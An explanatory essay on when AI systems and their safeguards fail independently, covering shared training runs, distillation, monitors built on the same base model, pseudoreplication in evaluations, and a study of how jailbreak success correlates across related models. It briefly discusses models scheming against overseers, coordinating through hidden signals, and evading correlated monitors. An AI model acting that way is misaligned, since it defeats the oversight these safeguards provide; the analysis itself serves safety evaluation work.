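# When AI systems count as independent: training runs, checkpoints and model families in safety comparisons

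## What it means for two AI systems to be independent

In AI safety, two systems are independent when the failure of one gives no information about whether the other will fail on the same case. Developers often rely on this property, usually without saying so. They put a filter in front of a chatbot, ask one model to review code that another wrote, or treat agreement among several models as evidence for an answer. These arrangements work best when the systems fail on different cases. But companies routinely build several models from one, check them with the same tests and run them on the same infrastructure, so two systems with different names may have much in common.

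### From random weights to a deployed agent

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to continue a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into six stages, from collecting data to updating the finished product. This section uses an imagined model, Heron, as an example in place of real ones.

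Heron's weights start as random numbers. Its developer picks a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. During pretraining, software feeds the model a passage, the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The whole continuous process, from the random starting values to the end of pretraining, is one training run. A second run with a different seed would start from different numbers and end with different weights, even on identical data.

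During a training run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and one run can produce many of them. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of what models report about themselves, draws its main results from 66 checkpoints, but these come from only two training runs, with 34 from the small model Pythia-410M and 32 from a model in the OLMo series. Eight of the OLMo checkpoints come from side branches. After a main stage of four trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the developer continued training from the last checkpoint along three separate branches, for a further 3 to 47 billion tokens. Even the longest branch added only about 1 percent to the text the model had already been trained on.

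After pretraining, Heron can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better one, using methods that include fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones). Heron also learns to refuse harmful requests at this stage.

Heron's developer now makes two more models. Heron Guard starts from the same pretrained checkpoint as Heron, and the developer fine-tunes it to flag Heron's dangerous actions. Heron Mini is smaller and starts from its own random weights, but it learns by imitating Heron's outputs. Training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model is called distillation.

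So far Heron only produces text. To turn it into an agent that fixes software, the developer adds a scaffold, which is code that passes files to the model, runs the commands it writes and stores its notes. The developer also adds safeguards, meaning any components intended to stop or catch harmful behaviour. Heron's three safeguards are its own trained refusals, a filter on incoming requests, and Heron Guard. Customers therefore use a system, not a bare model. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

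The developer can now say that a harmful request has to get past three safeguards, but these add less protection if they fail on the same requests.

### Independent failures

Take a stated set of cases, such as the harmful requests that a service receives in a year, and draw one at random. Let A be the event that the first system fails on it and B the event that the second system does. The failures are independent when

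P(A and B) = P(A)P(B).

If P(A) is above zero, independence is equivalent to P(B given A) = P(B). Learning that the first system failed does not change the probability that the second fails.

Suppose two filters each miss 1 harmful request in 100. If their misses are independent, both filters miss the same request 1 time in 10,000. But the miss rates alone don't establish that figure. If the filters miss exactly the same requests, the pair still misses 1 in 100 and the second filter adds nothing. If the second filter catches everything the first misses, the pair misses nothing. If the second filter misses half of what the first misses, the pair misses 1 in 200, which is fifty times the rate under independence.

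This tendency of failures to coincide is called correlation. It is positive when joint failures are more common than the product of the separate failure rates, zero when they match it, and negative when they are rarer. When failures are rare, even a small correlation can make joint failures much more common. On the usual scale, where 1 means that the two filters always fail together, a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint misses from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000.

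Independence matters more as a developer adds safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm follows only if all ten fail. The chance of harm is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but it stays at one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, however many techniques the developer adds. Engineers call layering protections in this way defence-in-depth, which the glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines as "multiple layers of independent safeguards". The protection depends mostly on that independence, which a list of safeguards does not establish.

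Knowing that the two systems never interact doesn't help much either. Suppose nine in ten harmful requests are easy and neither filter ever misses one. The remaining tenth are hard, and each filter misses a random one in ten of those, regardless of what the other filter does. Each filter still misses 1 request in 100 overall. Yet both miss the same request 1 time in 1,000, ten times as often as independence would imply, because hard requests are harder for both filters. A shared feature or event that affects both systems in this way is called a common cause. Separately trained models also share many of their errors in practice, so separate origins are a reason to expect less correlation but don't guarantee independence.

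The example also shows why the set of cases has to be specified first. An attacker who has learned to send only hard requests will get past both filters 1 time in 100, even though the filters haven't changed.

### Senses in which two AIs are "the same"

Common causes come from things that systems share. Asking whether two systems are the same AI is an imprecise way to find out what they share, because "the same AI" can mean several things. The forum post *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes several senses in which any two actions, even single tokens, can come from the same AI.

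| What is shared | Two actions come from "the same AI" when |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | the models behind them descend from one pretraining run, whatever fine-tuning followed |
| Exact weights | identical weights produced both |
| Context | the model had the same text before it each time |
| Activations | both depend on the same internal calculations |
| Memory | the processes behind them had access to one store of notes |
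| Reward | training gave both the same reward |
| Role in training | they answer kinds of prompt that training treated alike, such as the prompts of two debaters |

Heron and Heron Guard are the same AI if we identify AIs by their pretraining, but different AIs if we identify them by their exact weights. The post says that when a monitor shares a base model with the system it monitors, as here, it is intuitively unclear whether the two are the same AI.

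In a subtler example, Heron writes some code, and the scaffold then asks Heron to check it for security flaws. If the scaffold adds this request after the existing text, the reviewer uses activations (the temporary numbers a model computes as it processes text) that the writer also used. Any signal in them that now is the time to misbehave would be available both when writing and when reviewing. If the scaffold instead puts a new instruction at the beginning, those activations change, because in a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, the calculation at each token depends on everything before it. The writer and the reviewer then have the same weights and much of the same text but no longer share activations. This closes one channel between them but does not make them independent, since identical weights may well produce a similar signal again.

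Models with different weights can also share an incentive. The post describes a hypothetical conversation in which Claude and GPT, models from rival companies, take turns while training rewards them as if they were a single player. Their incentive is the same because they have the same context and reward, even though their weights and activations differ.

The post gives three reasons to care about shared training history in particular: scheming, where a model covertly works against its overseers, is more correlated across models with a common history; such models might have similar misaligned goals; and similar internal concepts might make it easier for them to settle on a hidden signal. These arguments are plausible, but the post does not test them. It also expresses uncertainty about how much the last row of the table matters. Later writing has added further candidates. *The Artificial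 Self*, for instance, argues that one can coherently draw the boundary of an AI around the instance, the model or the persona. A safety argument has to identify what the systems share that could make both fail, but it does not have to settle which boundary is the true one.

### Training, selection and actuation families

For that purpose, the seven senses are finer than necessary in some places and leave gaps in others. None of them covers two models that passed the same flawed test, or two monitors that share an off switch. The phrase "distinct families" has no standard definition, though it would be a convenient way to describe the systems a safety argument needs. The three kinds of family that follow are working definitions, each based on one type of common cause.

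A training family consists of systems whose weights descend from one training run, or that learned from one another's outputs. Heron, all its checkpoints, Heron Guard and Heron Mini belong to one training family, though Heron Mini's membership is debatable. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) counts two models as independent if their random starting weights came from different seeds, even if they were trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, also treat distilled models as unrelated, because their method detects shared ancestry in the weights, not similar behaviour. Considering only ancestry is right for finding out who copied whose weights, but it is too narrow for assessing joint failure, in which two systems fail on the same case, because a student that imitates its teacher's answers can pick up its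 teacher's mistakes.

Under a strict reading of "learned from one another's outputs", the broader definition could put most recent models in one family. Developers now use model-written text widely; Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data "generated by other models" among the training material. The definition therefore needs a threshold, and setting one requires a judgement about how much training on other models' outputs matters for the failure in question.

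Models trained with different seeds can also belong to the same training family. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) compares models trained with three seeds and rightly does not treat them as three points on one trajectory. But each seed affected only eight steps of additional training on a small, already finished model, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The three results for that model come from separate repetitions of the tuning, and all three descend from the same original training run.

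A selection family consists of systems that developers chose or tuned with the same tests, graders or reward signals. Suppose Heron's developer trains another model, Kestrel, from a new seed, on different data and without any of Heron's outputs. Kestrel is outside Heron's training family. But if the developer picks the final version of each by its score on the same safety test, the two are in the same selection family, and a kind of harm that the test misses can remain in both.

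An actuation family consists of systems that need the same inputs, tools, permissions or switches to have any effect. Suppose Kestrel and Heron Guard both monitor the coding agent, and each can halt it only by sending a command to the same shutdown service. If that service is down, neither can halt the agent, even if both detect the danger.

Two systems can share one of these families but not the others. Sharing a family means that their failures could have a common cause, but it doesn't establish how often they fail together.

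Different product names don't show that two systems are independent. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two products "sharing identical model weights", according to the Anthropic system card, but they have different safeguards. The same is true of their successors, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Agreement between Fable and Mythos is therefore not independent confirmation, although a request that Fable's extra filters block may well get through to Mythos.

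One name can also cover several models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. An evaluator who compared Fable 5.2 with Opus 4.8 on dangerous cybersecurity requests could end up comparing Opus 4.8 with itself. A name can cover different versions of a model too. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the outside evaluator METR tested an early version of the model that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

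Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent either. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the coding company built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. A customer who has Kimi K2.5 review Composer 2's code is therefore using two models from the same training family.

Apple's models are harder to classify. In a joint statement with Apple, Google (2026) announced that the next Apple Foundation Models would be based on its Gemini models. Apple's vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, later called them "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", according to the article *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. By that description, they belong to Gemini's training family under the working definition, but would count as independent under the narrower, seed-based definition if their starting weights were Apple's own. Apple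 calls its five models a "family" and reports that they "shared a common initial foundation" before specialising, which could mean either a shared set of weights or a shared recipe.

A reader can learn even less about selection and actuation from a name. Cursor relied partly on internal evaluations to choose Kimi K2.5, then trained Composer 2 in the same scaffold that customers use, with equivalent tools. A reader couldn't infer either fact from Moonshot's name on the original model. If a customer runs models from two unrelated companies in a single scaffold, a fault in the scaffold's permissions can disable both.

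## Decide what the comparison has to show

The purpose of a comparison between two systems determines whether it matters that they share a family. Safety arguments use such comparisons to support three claims, and the evidence for all three can look much the same: a list of models and their scores.

A redundancy claim is that one safeguard will catch what another misses, which requires systems that differ. A transfer claim is that test results for one model hold for another, so the developer can skip some of the testing. This requires the models to be alike. A generality claim is that a training method reliably produces safe models, and didn't just produce one by luck. Supporting it requires many separate runs of the method.

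### One pair of checkpoints under three claims

Suppose Heron's developer saves two checkpoints of Heron Guard a week apart during tuning and tests both on the same 1,000 recorded dangerous actions. The earlier checkpoint misses 30 and the later one misses 31, with 28 misses in common. The two therefore give the same result on 995 of the 1,000.

These results strongly support a transfer claim, because someone who had tested only the earlier checkpoint would have predicted the later one's miss rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. They are also strong evidence against a redundancy claim. If the developer runs both checkpoints as monitors, the pair still misses 28 actions, compared with about one if their failures were independent. The results provide almost no evidence for or against a generality claim, because both checkpoints come from one run. If the developer repeated the whole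 method from new random weights, the resulting monitor might miss 10 actions or 100.

If the developer skips tests of the later checkpoint because the earlier results carry over, it has assumed that the two checkpoints miss the same things. It can't then count on the later checkpoint to catch what the earlier one misses.

Real models show a similar pattern. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took small models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets and gave every one the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Between two models from one pretraining run, these rates had a correlation of 0.984. Between models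 from separate runs on the same data, it was 0.811. The models within a run were separately tuned copies, not successive checkpoints, but the lesson for a developer is the same: 0.984 is good news for transfer and bad news for redundancy. (0.811 isn't very good news for redundancy either.)

Redundancy depends on what share of the first safeguard's misses the second one catches, so that is the number to look for. Difference alone isn't enough, because a filter that misses nine in ten dangerous actions at random fails independently of Heron Guard but catches only a tenth of what Heron Guard misses.

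A transfer claim can hold for two similar models as tested and still fail once both receive more training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) split one checkpoint of a small OLMo model into six branches and trained each on a different kind of text, adding about 1 percent to the model's earlier training data. After identical fine-tuning, the branches scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and capability. All six then went through the same further round of training on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The branch trained on ordinary web text before fine-tuning lost 32 points on refusal, while the one trained on safety text lost 24.

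### Pseudoreplication

Ten checkpoints of one run are repeated measurements of that run, so it is a mistake to count them as ten independent pieces of evidence for a training method. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, coined the term pseudoreplication for statistical tests that treat measurements as independent repetitions of an experiment when they are not.

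One of his examples is about how fast maple leaves rot at the bottom of a lake. A researcher puts eight bags of leaves at one spot a metre down and eight at another spot ten metres down. A month later, the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. This shows that the two spots differ, but not that depth is the reason. The eight bags at each depth count as only one unit for testing the effect of depth, because they share a spot, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

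Taking more measurements can make a false finding more likely. Hurlbert also imagines a field whose two halves seem identical but hold 52 and 50 beetles per square metre. A researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, then samples both. As the number of samples from each half grows, a standard test becomes almost certain to find an "effect", because the halves differed all along. If the researcher had instead divided the field into many small plots and sprayed a random selection, the false alarm rate would have stayed at the intended 5 percent. A developer that compares two training methods using one run of each can make the same mistake. Any two runs differ a little, so with enough checkpoints the developer will find a "significant" difference even if the methods are identical.

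Treating checkpoints from one training run as independent is closest to what Hurlbert calls temporal pseudoreplication, in which a researcher samples one unit on successive dates and treats the dates as separate units. He doesn't object to the repeated sampling, which gives a more precise picture of that unit. He advises reducing each unit to a single number, usually the mean of its samples, and doing the statistics on those numbers. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a 2026 guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends the same approach by default for computer experiments. It counts a million data packets from one run of a network simulation as "one experimental unit, observed a million times".

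The mistake is common even where people know about it. Hurlbert found it in 27 percent of 176 ecological experiments, and in 48 percent of those that used statistical tests. More than thirty years later, *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) checked 200 papers in which researchers treated parent animals and measured the offspring. In 22 percent, the researchers had clearly counted the right unit, in 46 percent they had counted the wrong one, and the rest gave too little information to tell.

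Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, argues that the worry about pseudoreplication comes from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing and statistical independence. Hurlbert pointed out, twenty years after his original paper, that valid tests exist for some kinds of unreplicated experiment. This dispute is mostly about when a significance test is legitimate, but the case against counting checkpoints as independent needs only a weaker premise, that checkpoints from the same run resemble each other more than checkpoints from different runs do.

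Hurlbert thought unreplicated experiments could still be worthwhile. He praised the Canadian experiments that fertilised whole lakes, which are hard to replicate, and made their case with clear results and hardly any statistical tests. A leading AI developer is in a similar position, since a second pretraining run could take months. It can reasonably report what happened in its one run, but it should not compute an error bar from that run's checkpoints and present it as uncertainty about the method.

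### Clustered errors in AI evaluation

AI evaluators have begun to correct for a related problem in their test questions. The usual formula for the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, assumes that the questions are independent. But a reading test may ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong together. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from Anthropic, Miller (2024) therefore treats each such group of questions as a cluster and adds a term for how much the scores within it move together. If they move together perfectly, each cluster counts as one observation, and if they don't move together at all, the result is the same as with the usual formula. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the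 0.44 given by the usual formula.

Software such as *evalci* (2026) now does these calculations, though according to its documentation the field still mostly reports scores without error bars. In *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement, the US standards agency NIST asks evaluators to state whether they are estimating accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark or accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The same data can be used for both estimates, but the uncertainty is usually larger for the wider population.

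This advice is sound, but an error bar of Miller's kind on Heron's safety score shows only how much the score might change with different questions. Estimating how much it might change if the developer trained Heron again requires using training runs as the clusters.

### How much another checkpoint adds

The calculation is short. Let y_ij be the safety score of checkpoint j from run i, and write it as

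y_ij = μ + b_i + w_ij.

Here μ is the average score that the training method would produce over many runs, which is what a generality claim is about. The term b_i is how far run i's average lies from μ, and w_ij is how far the checkpoint's score lies from its run's average. The standard deviations of these two terms are s_b (the spread between runs) and s_w (the spread within a run). We assume for now that all the deviations are independent.

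Now test C checkpoints from each of R runs and take the mean of all the scores. It equals μ, plus the average of R run deviations, plus the average of RC checkpoint deviations. Averaging k independent deviations divides their variance (the square of the standard deviation) by k, so the variance of the mean is

s_b²/R + s_w²/(RC).

The standard error is the square root of this. C appears only in the second term, so extra checkpoints can reduce the error from variation within runs but not from variation between runs.

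The result can also be put as an effective number, meaning how many fully independent models would give an equally precise mean. Let r = s_b²/(s_b² + s_w²), the share of the variance that lies between runs. It is also the correlation between two checkpoints of one run, because b_i is the only part of their scores that they share. For n checkpoints from a single run, the variance of the mean is then (s_b² + s_w²)(1 + (n−1)r)/n. With n_eff independent models it would be (s_b² + s_w²)/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives

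n_eff = n/(1 + (n−1)r).

For several runs of C checkpoints each, the same formula with n = C gives the effective number for each run, and the total is the sum of these numbers.

Suppose the spread is 3 points between runs and 1 point within a run, so that r is 0.9.

| Models tested | Standard error of the mean (points) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 checkpoint from 1 run | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 checkpoints from 1 run | 3.0 | 1.1 |
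| 1,000 checkpoints from 1 run | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 checkpoints from each of 5 runs | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| 1 checkpoint from each of 10 runs | 1.0 | 10 |

If results from checkpoints of the same run have a correlation (r) of about 0.9, testing nine more checkpoints after the first adds only about 0.1 to the effective number of independent models (n_eff). Another 990 add almost nothing, because n_eff can't exceed 1/r. Testing two checkpoints from each of five runs also takes ten tests, but the standard error is less than half what it would be with ten checkpoints from one run.

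A developer with only the ten checkpoints from one run would not notice the problem in its data. The checkpoints' scores have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the usual formula gives a standard error of 1/√10, or 0.32 points, which is almost ten times too small for a claim about the method. That figure is roughly right for a claim about the average checkpoint of that run, because b_i is then part of what the developer wants to measure, rather than a source of error.

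If anything, the formula overstates the effective number for checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so their scores will tend to deviate from the run's average in the same direction, and the score may drift as training continues. The effective number also describes only how precise an average is, so 5.3 doesn't mean 5.3 layers of defence. Protection depends on whether the systems fail on the same cases. When some pairs of systems are more closely related than others, a full table of correlations has to replace the single r.

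The spreads in the example are invented, but Chang and colleagues measured real ones. Across their 150 models, the average rate of non-refusal had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between pretraining runs on the same data and 2.1 points between repetitions of the safety training. Randomness in the models' answers added only 0.15 points, so collecting more answers from the same model would barely have helped. With one model, the estimate of the average for a dataset had a standard error of 3.4 points. Using four safety-trained copies from a single pretraining run reduced this to 2.9, using two models from separate runs reduced it to 2.4, and using three from separate runs reduced it to 2.0. These figures are too uncertain to establish that two runs are better than four copies. Reducing the error to 1 point would take about 12 runs with one model each, and with fewer than eight runs, no number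 of extra copies would be enough.

Errors of this size can reverse a conclusion. When Chang and colleagues compared pairs of datasets using one model from each, 23.4 percent of the time the ranking was the opposite of the one based on six-model averages.

A single run provides no estimate of the spread between runs, and a few runs may provide a bad one. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes that AI agents keep for themselves, ran five models on each of nine seeds. These seeds set up the agents' task, not a training run. After three seeds, the choice of seed seemed to account for 2 percent of the variation. After nine, the estimate was 69 percent. At that level, the 45 runs carried as much information as 12 independent ones, and the study concludes that it should have used more seeds instead of more models.

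The spread also depends on what the evaluator measures. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds, accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change they made to the data or method. Yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and at similar length. One run might have been enough to show that the method controls the language of the reasoning, but not that it improves accuracy. The study recommends repeating one training run with a new seed before comparing methods.

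### Finding the unit to count

Lazic and colleagues distinguish what a claim is about, what receives the treatment and what researchers measure. In AI these are often a training method, a training run and a checkpoint. The right unit to count is usually the one that would have to be repeated from scratch to test the claim again. Researchers may be tempted to count checkpoints instead because there are so many of them.

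If the claim is that a complete training method produces safe models, each repetition has to start from new random weights, so the unit is the training run. For this claim, the 66 checkpoints in *Who Put the I in AI?* count as two units, one for each model series. If the claim is only that a certain kind of post-training makes Heron's pretrained model safe, the developer can reuse that model, and each repetition of the post-training counts as a unit. To extend the claim to pretrained models in general, the developer would also need several pretrained models. Lazic and colleagues similarly argue that a researcher needs several strains each of outbred and inbred mice to show that outbred mice are smarter, however many animals each strain contains.

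Testing the claim that Heron Guard catches what the request filter misses requires no retraining. The evaluator leaves both safeguards as they are and collects new attacks, so the unit is the attack, and twenty rewordings of one attack may count for little more than one. Each test of the claim that safety results survive Heron's monthly updates requires another update, so a developer that has run 10,000 test prompts before and after a single update has tested that claim once.

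## Why checkpoints of one training run fail together

Checkpoints of one training run have different weights but tend to miss the same dangerous actions. The main reason seems to be that chance affects a run mostly early in training, when the starting weights, the order of the data and even rounding differences in the hardware push it towards one of many possible solutions. Further training mostly refines that solution, so later checkpoints have the same weaknesses.

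### How a run settles on one solution

The loss measures how badly a model predicts its training data. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so researchers often picture training as a walk across a landscape, where the weights are the position and the loss is the height. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill. The landscape has a great many low regions, and two networks that reach different ones can have equally low loss but give different answers.

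To test whether two trained networks lie in the same region, researchers mix their weights. If the networks have weights θ₁ and θ₂, then αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1, is a point on the straight line between them. Writing L for the loss, the barrier between the networks is the largest value along that line of

L(αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1−α)L(θ₂)].

Suppose both networks have a loss of 2. If every mixture of them also has a loss of about 2, the barrier is about zero and the networks lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. This is called linear mode connectivity. If the halfway mixture has a loss of 7, the barrier is at least 5 and the networks lie in different basins.

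Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used this test in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* to find out when a run settles. They partly trained an image classifier, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with different random choices, such as the order of the images. Both copies ended in the same basin if they were made late enough in training. The threshold was 3 percent of the way through for a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 20 percent for a larger network on ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in a thousand classes.

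*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) measured the sensitivity more precisely by removing all other randomness. They copied a network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same images in the same order. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different basins. Half a percent of the way through, the same small changes had much less effect, and by the halfway point only very large ones produced any barrier. Reordering the neurons to line up the two networks didn't remove the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different things rather than the same solution in a different arrangement.

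Hardware alone can introduce changes of this kind. Chang and colleagues started three runs of a one-billion-parameter language model with the same seed, code and settings. The weights differed by a few parts in a million after the first step and by 2 percent by step 100. A likely cause is that graphics chips add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding and therefore the total. They also repeated an earlier run in full with the same seed. The distance between the two runs' final weights was 94 percent of the distance between the final weights of runs with different seeds. Two runs with the same seed should therefore be counted as separate training runs.

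Post-training moves the weights much less. Chang and colleagues measured this by accident when they tried to reproduce a fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They started from the weights named on the model card and finished 4,955 units from Ai2's version (measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between weights). Two of their own attempts, with the examples in different orders, finished only 43 units apart. Ai2 had actually started from a different branch in the same repository, and when Chang and colleagues started there too, they finished 16 units from Ai2's version. The models' failures also depended on the starting weights. After the next round of tuning, the correlation between their model's non-refusal rates and those of Ai2's model, across 4,452 harmful prompts, was 0.95 with the right starting weights and 0.81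 with the wrong ones.

The single-basin description fits image classifiers best. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stay in one basin and make similar mistakes, while networks trained from random weights do neither. But *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) concluded that a pretrained language model may favour a small set of basins instead of one, and that fine-tuned models in the same basin tend to generalise to new data in the same way.

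More pretraining doesn't always lower the barriers between fine-tuned models either. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, small changes produced the largest barriers when fine-tuning started from the last checkpoint. So two fine-tuned versions of Heron could end up in different basins. The theory gives a reason to expect similar failures, but we need direct tests to know how similar they are.

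### Shared mistakes in image classifiers

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained image classifiers from several random starting points, saved checkpoints along the way, and counted how often two checkpoints gave an image different labels. Checkpoints from one run mostly agreed, while networks from separate starting points disagreed much more, even when they were equally accurate. The weights of networks from separate starting points were also no more aligned than random ones.

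Fort and colleagues also tried to create variety with little computation by altering a finished network in four ways, such as switching off random parts of it or moving its weights in random directions. A less accurate network usually disagrees more with any other network, so they divided the rate of disagreement by the altered network's error rate. On this measure, separate training runs gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than any of the alterations, and their advantage was larger for harder tasks and stronger networks.

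One basin can hold more variety than this suggests. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) built ensembles, which are groups of networks that combine their predictions, whose members all stayed in one basin. They split one run into branches soon after it had settled, whereas Fort and colleagues had altered finished networks. They also made a version in which each branch learned to imitate a network from a separate run. The table gives their percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and the gain from combining the networks.

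| Members of the ensemble | Average member | Combined | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 73.44 | 78.15 | 4.71 |
| Branches of one run | 73.53 | 75.92 | 2.39 |
| Branches of one run that imitate separate runs | 75.33 | 77.56 | 2.23 |

When trained by imitation, an ensemble from a single basin came within 0.6 points of one from separate runs. Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin has, in principle, enough variety for competitive accuracy, though they could find that variety only by learning from networks in other basins.

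For redundancy, the last column is more informative than the combined accuracy, because combining networks helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. The imitating branches gained no more from being combined than the ordinary branches did, and both gained about half as much as separate runs. Most of the imitating branches' improvement came from better individual networks. The results on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of images, show the same pattern, with gains of 7.5, 4.0 and 3.9 points.

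Lion and colleagues also combined successive checkpoints from one long run, with as much training between checkpoints as a whole separate run would need. On CIFAR-10 this worked almost as well as combining separate runs, with 94.0 percent accuracy against 94.4. But on CIFAR-100 it reached only 74.95 percent, lower than any other ensemble in the table. Combining successive checkpoints can therefore correct some of their individual mistakes, but it is an inefficient way to do so.

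### Twins from one pretraining run

Chang and colleagues tested whether the same holds for language models that have learned to refuse harmful requests. For their jailbreak study, they started with 75 pretrained models (three per dataset), each with one billion parameters, and tuned two models from each, which they call twins. This gave them 150 models. The post-training consisted of fine-tuning on a mixture that included safety data, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers.

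Each model gave 20 responses to each of the 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and another model, WildGuard, judged whether each response was a refusal. A model's profile is its set of non-refusal rates on these prompts. Chang and colleagues adjusted the correlations between profiles for the noise from sampling only 20 responses per prompt. Without this adjustment, even identical models would have a correlation below 1.

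| What the two models share before post-training | All 25 datasets | One dataset studied in more detail |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| The dataset and seed, but not the run | not tested | 0.844 |
| The dataset only | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Neither dataset nor run | 0.779 | not reported |

Models that share neither a dataset nor a run still have a correlation of 0.779, because there are some prompts that almost every model refuses and others that almost every model fails on. Sharing a dataset raises the correlation by 0.032 from that baseline, and sharing the run as well raises it by another 0.173, more than five times as much. Twins were the most similar in all 25 datasets.

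Chang and colleagues also removed the common difficulty more directly. About 1,200 of the prompts each combine one of 300 requests with one of 91 jailbreak templates, so they could estimate the separate effect of each template and each request on each model. Before they subtracted these effects, the correlation between twins was 0.210 higher than between models from separate runs on the same data. Afterwards it was 0.525 higher. So twins tend to fail on the same combinations of template and request, in addition to sharing weaknesses to individual templates and requests.

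A correlation of 0.984 means that the twins' failure rates rise and fall together across prompts, not that both twins fail on 98 percent of attempts. If each twin fails to refuse a certain prompt half the time, their failure rates on that prompt are identical, but both will fail on the same attempt only one time in four if the software samples their responses independently.

The study also compared models on the tenth of prompts where one model fails most often. That model's twin fails on them 99.4 percent as often, a model from another run on the same data 93.1 percent as often, and a model from another run on different data 91.9 percent as often. A model from a second pretraining run is therefore less redundant than a twin, but it is still a weak safeguard on these prompts if it has had the same safety training.

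The differences between twins and models from separate runs are larger when an evaluator wants to identify the most effective attack. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on its twin in 67 percent of cases, but on a model from another run in only 27 percent. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order was reversed on the twin 2.2 percent of the time and on a model from a separate run 25.3 percent of the time. The 67 percent figure for twins is not higher partly because the leading templates can be almost tied, and sampling noise then determines which one ranks first.

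#### What the twins have in common

To test whether the shared seed was the cause, Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. Models from these reruns had an average correlation of 0.844 with the original run's models and with each other. This was higher than the correlation between models from separate runs, but by less than a fifth of the gap between separate runs and twins. The increase did not appear on harmless prompts, where the same-seed models were slightly less alike than models with different seeds.

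They also trained one run with the starting weights of a first model and the data order of a second, and another with the reverse. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only the starting weights or only the data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. With just one run of each kind, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but not one that made models nearly as similar as twins. Twins seem to be alike because they come from the same finished run, including all the chance effects of the hardware, and a developer cannot recreate that run from a list of settings.

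The safety data doesn't explain the result either. Chang and colleagues replaced it with the same amount of other public safety data for the three models pretrained on one dataset, and the twins' lead over separate runs was 0.178, compared with 0.175 before. The lead was 0.204 at 150 million parameters and 0.211 at 300 million.

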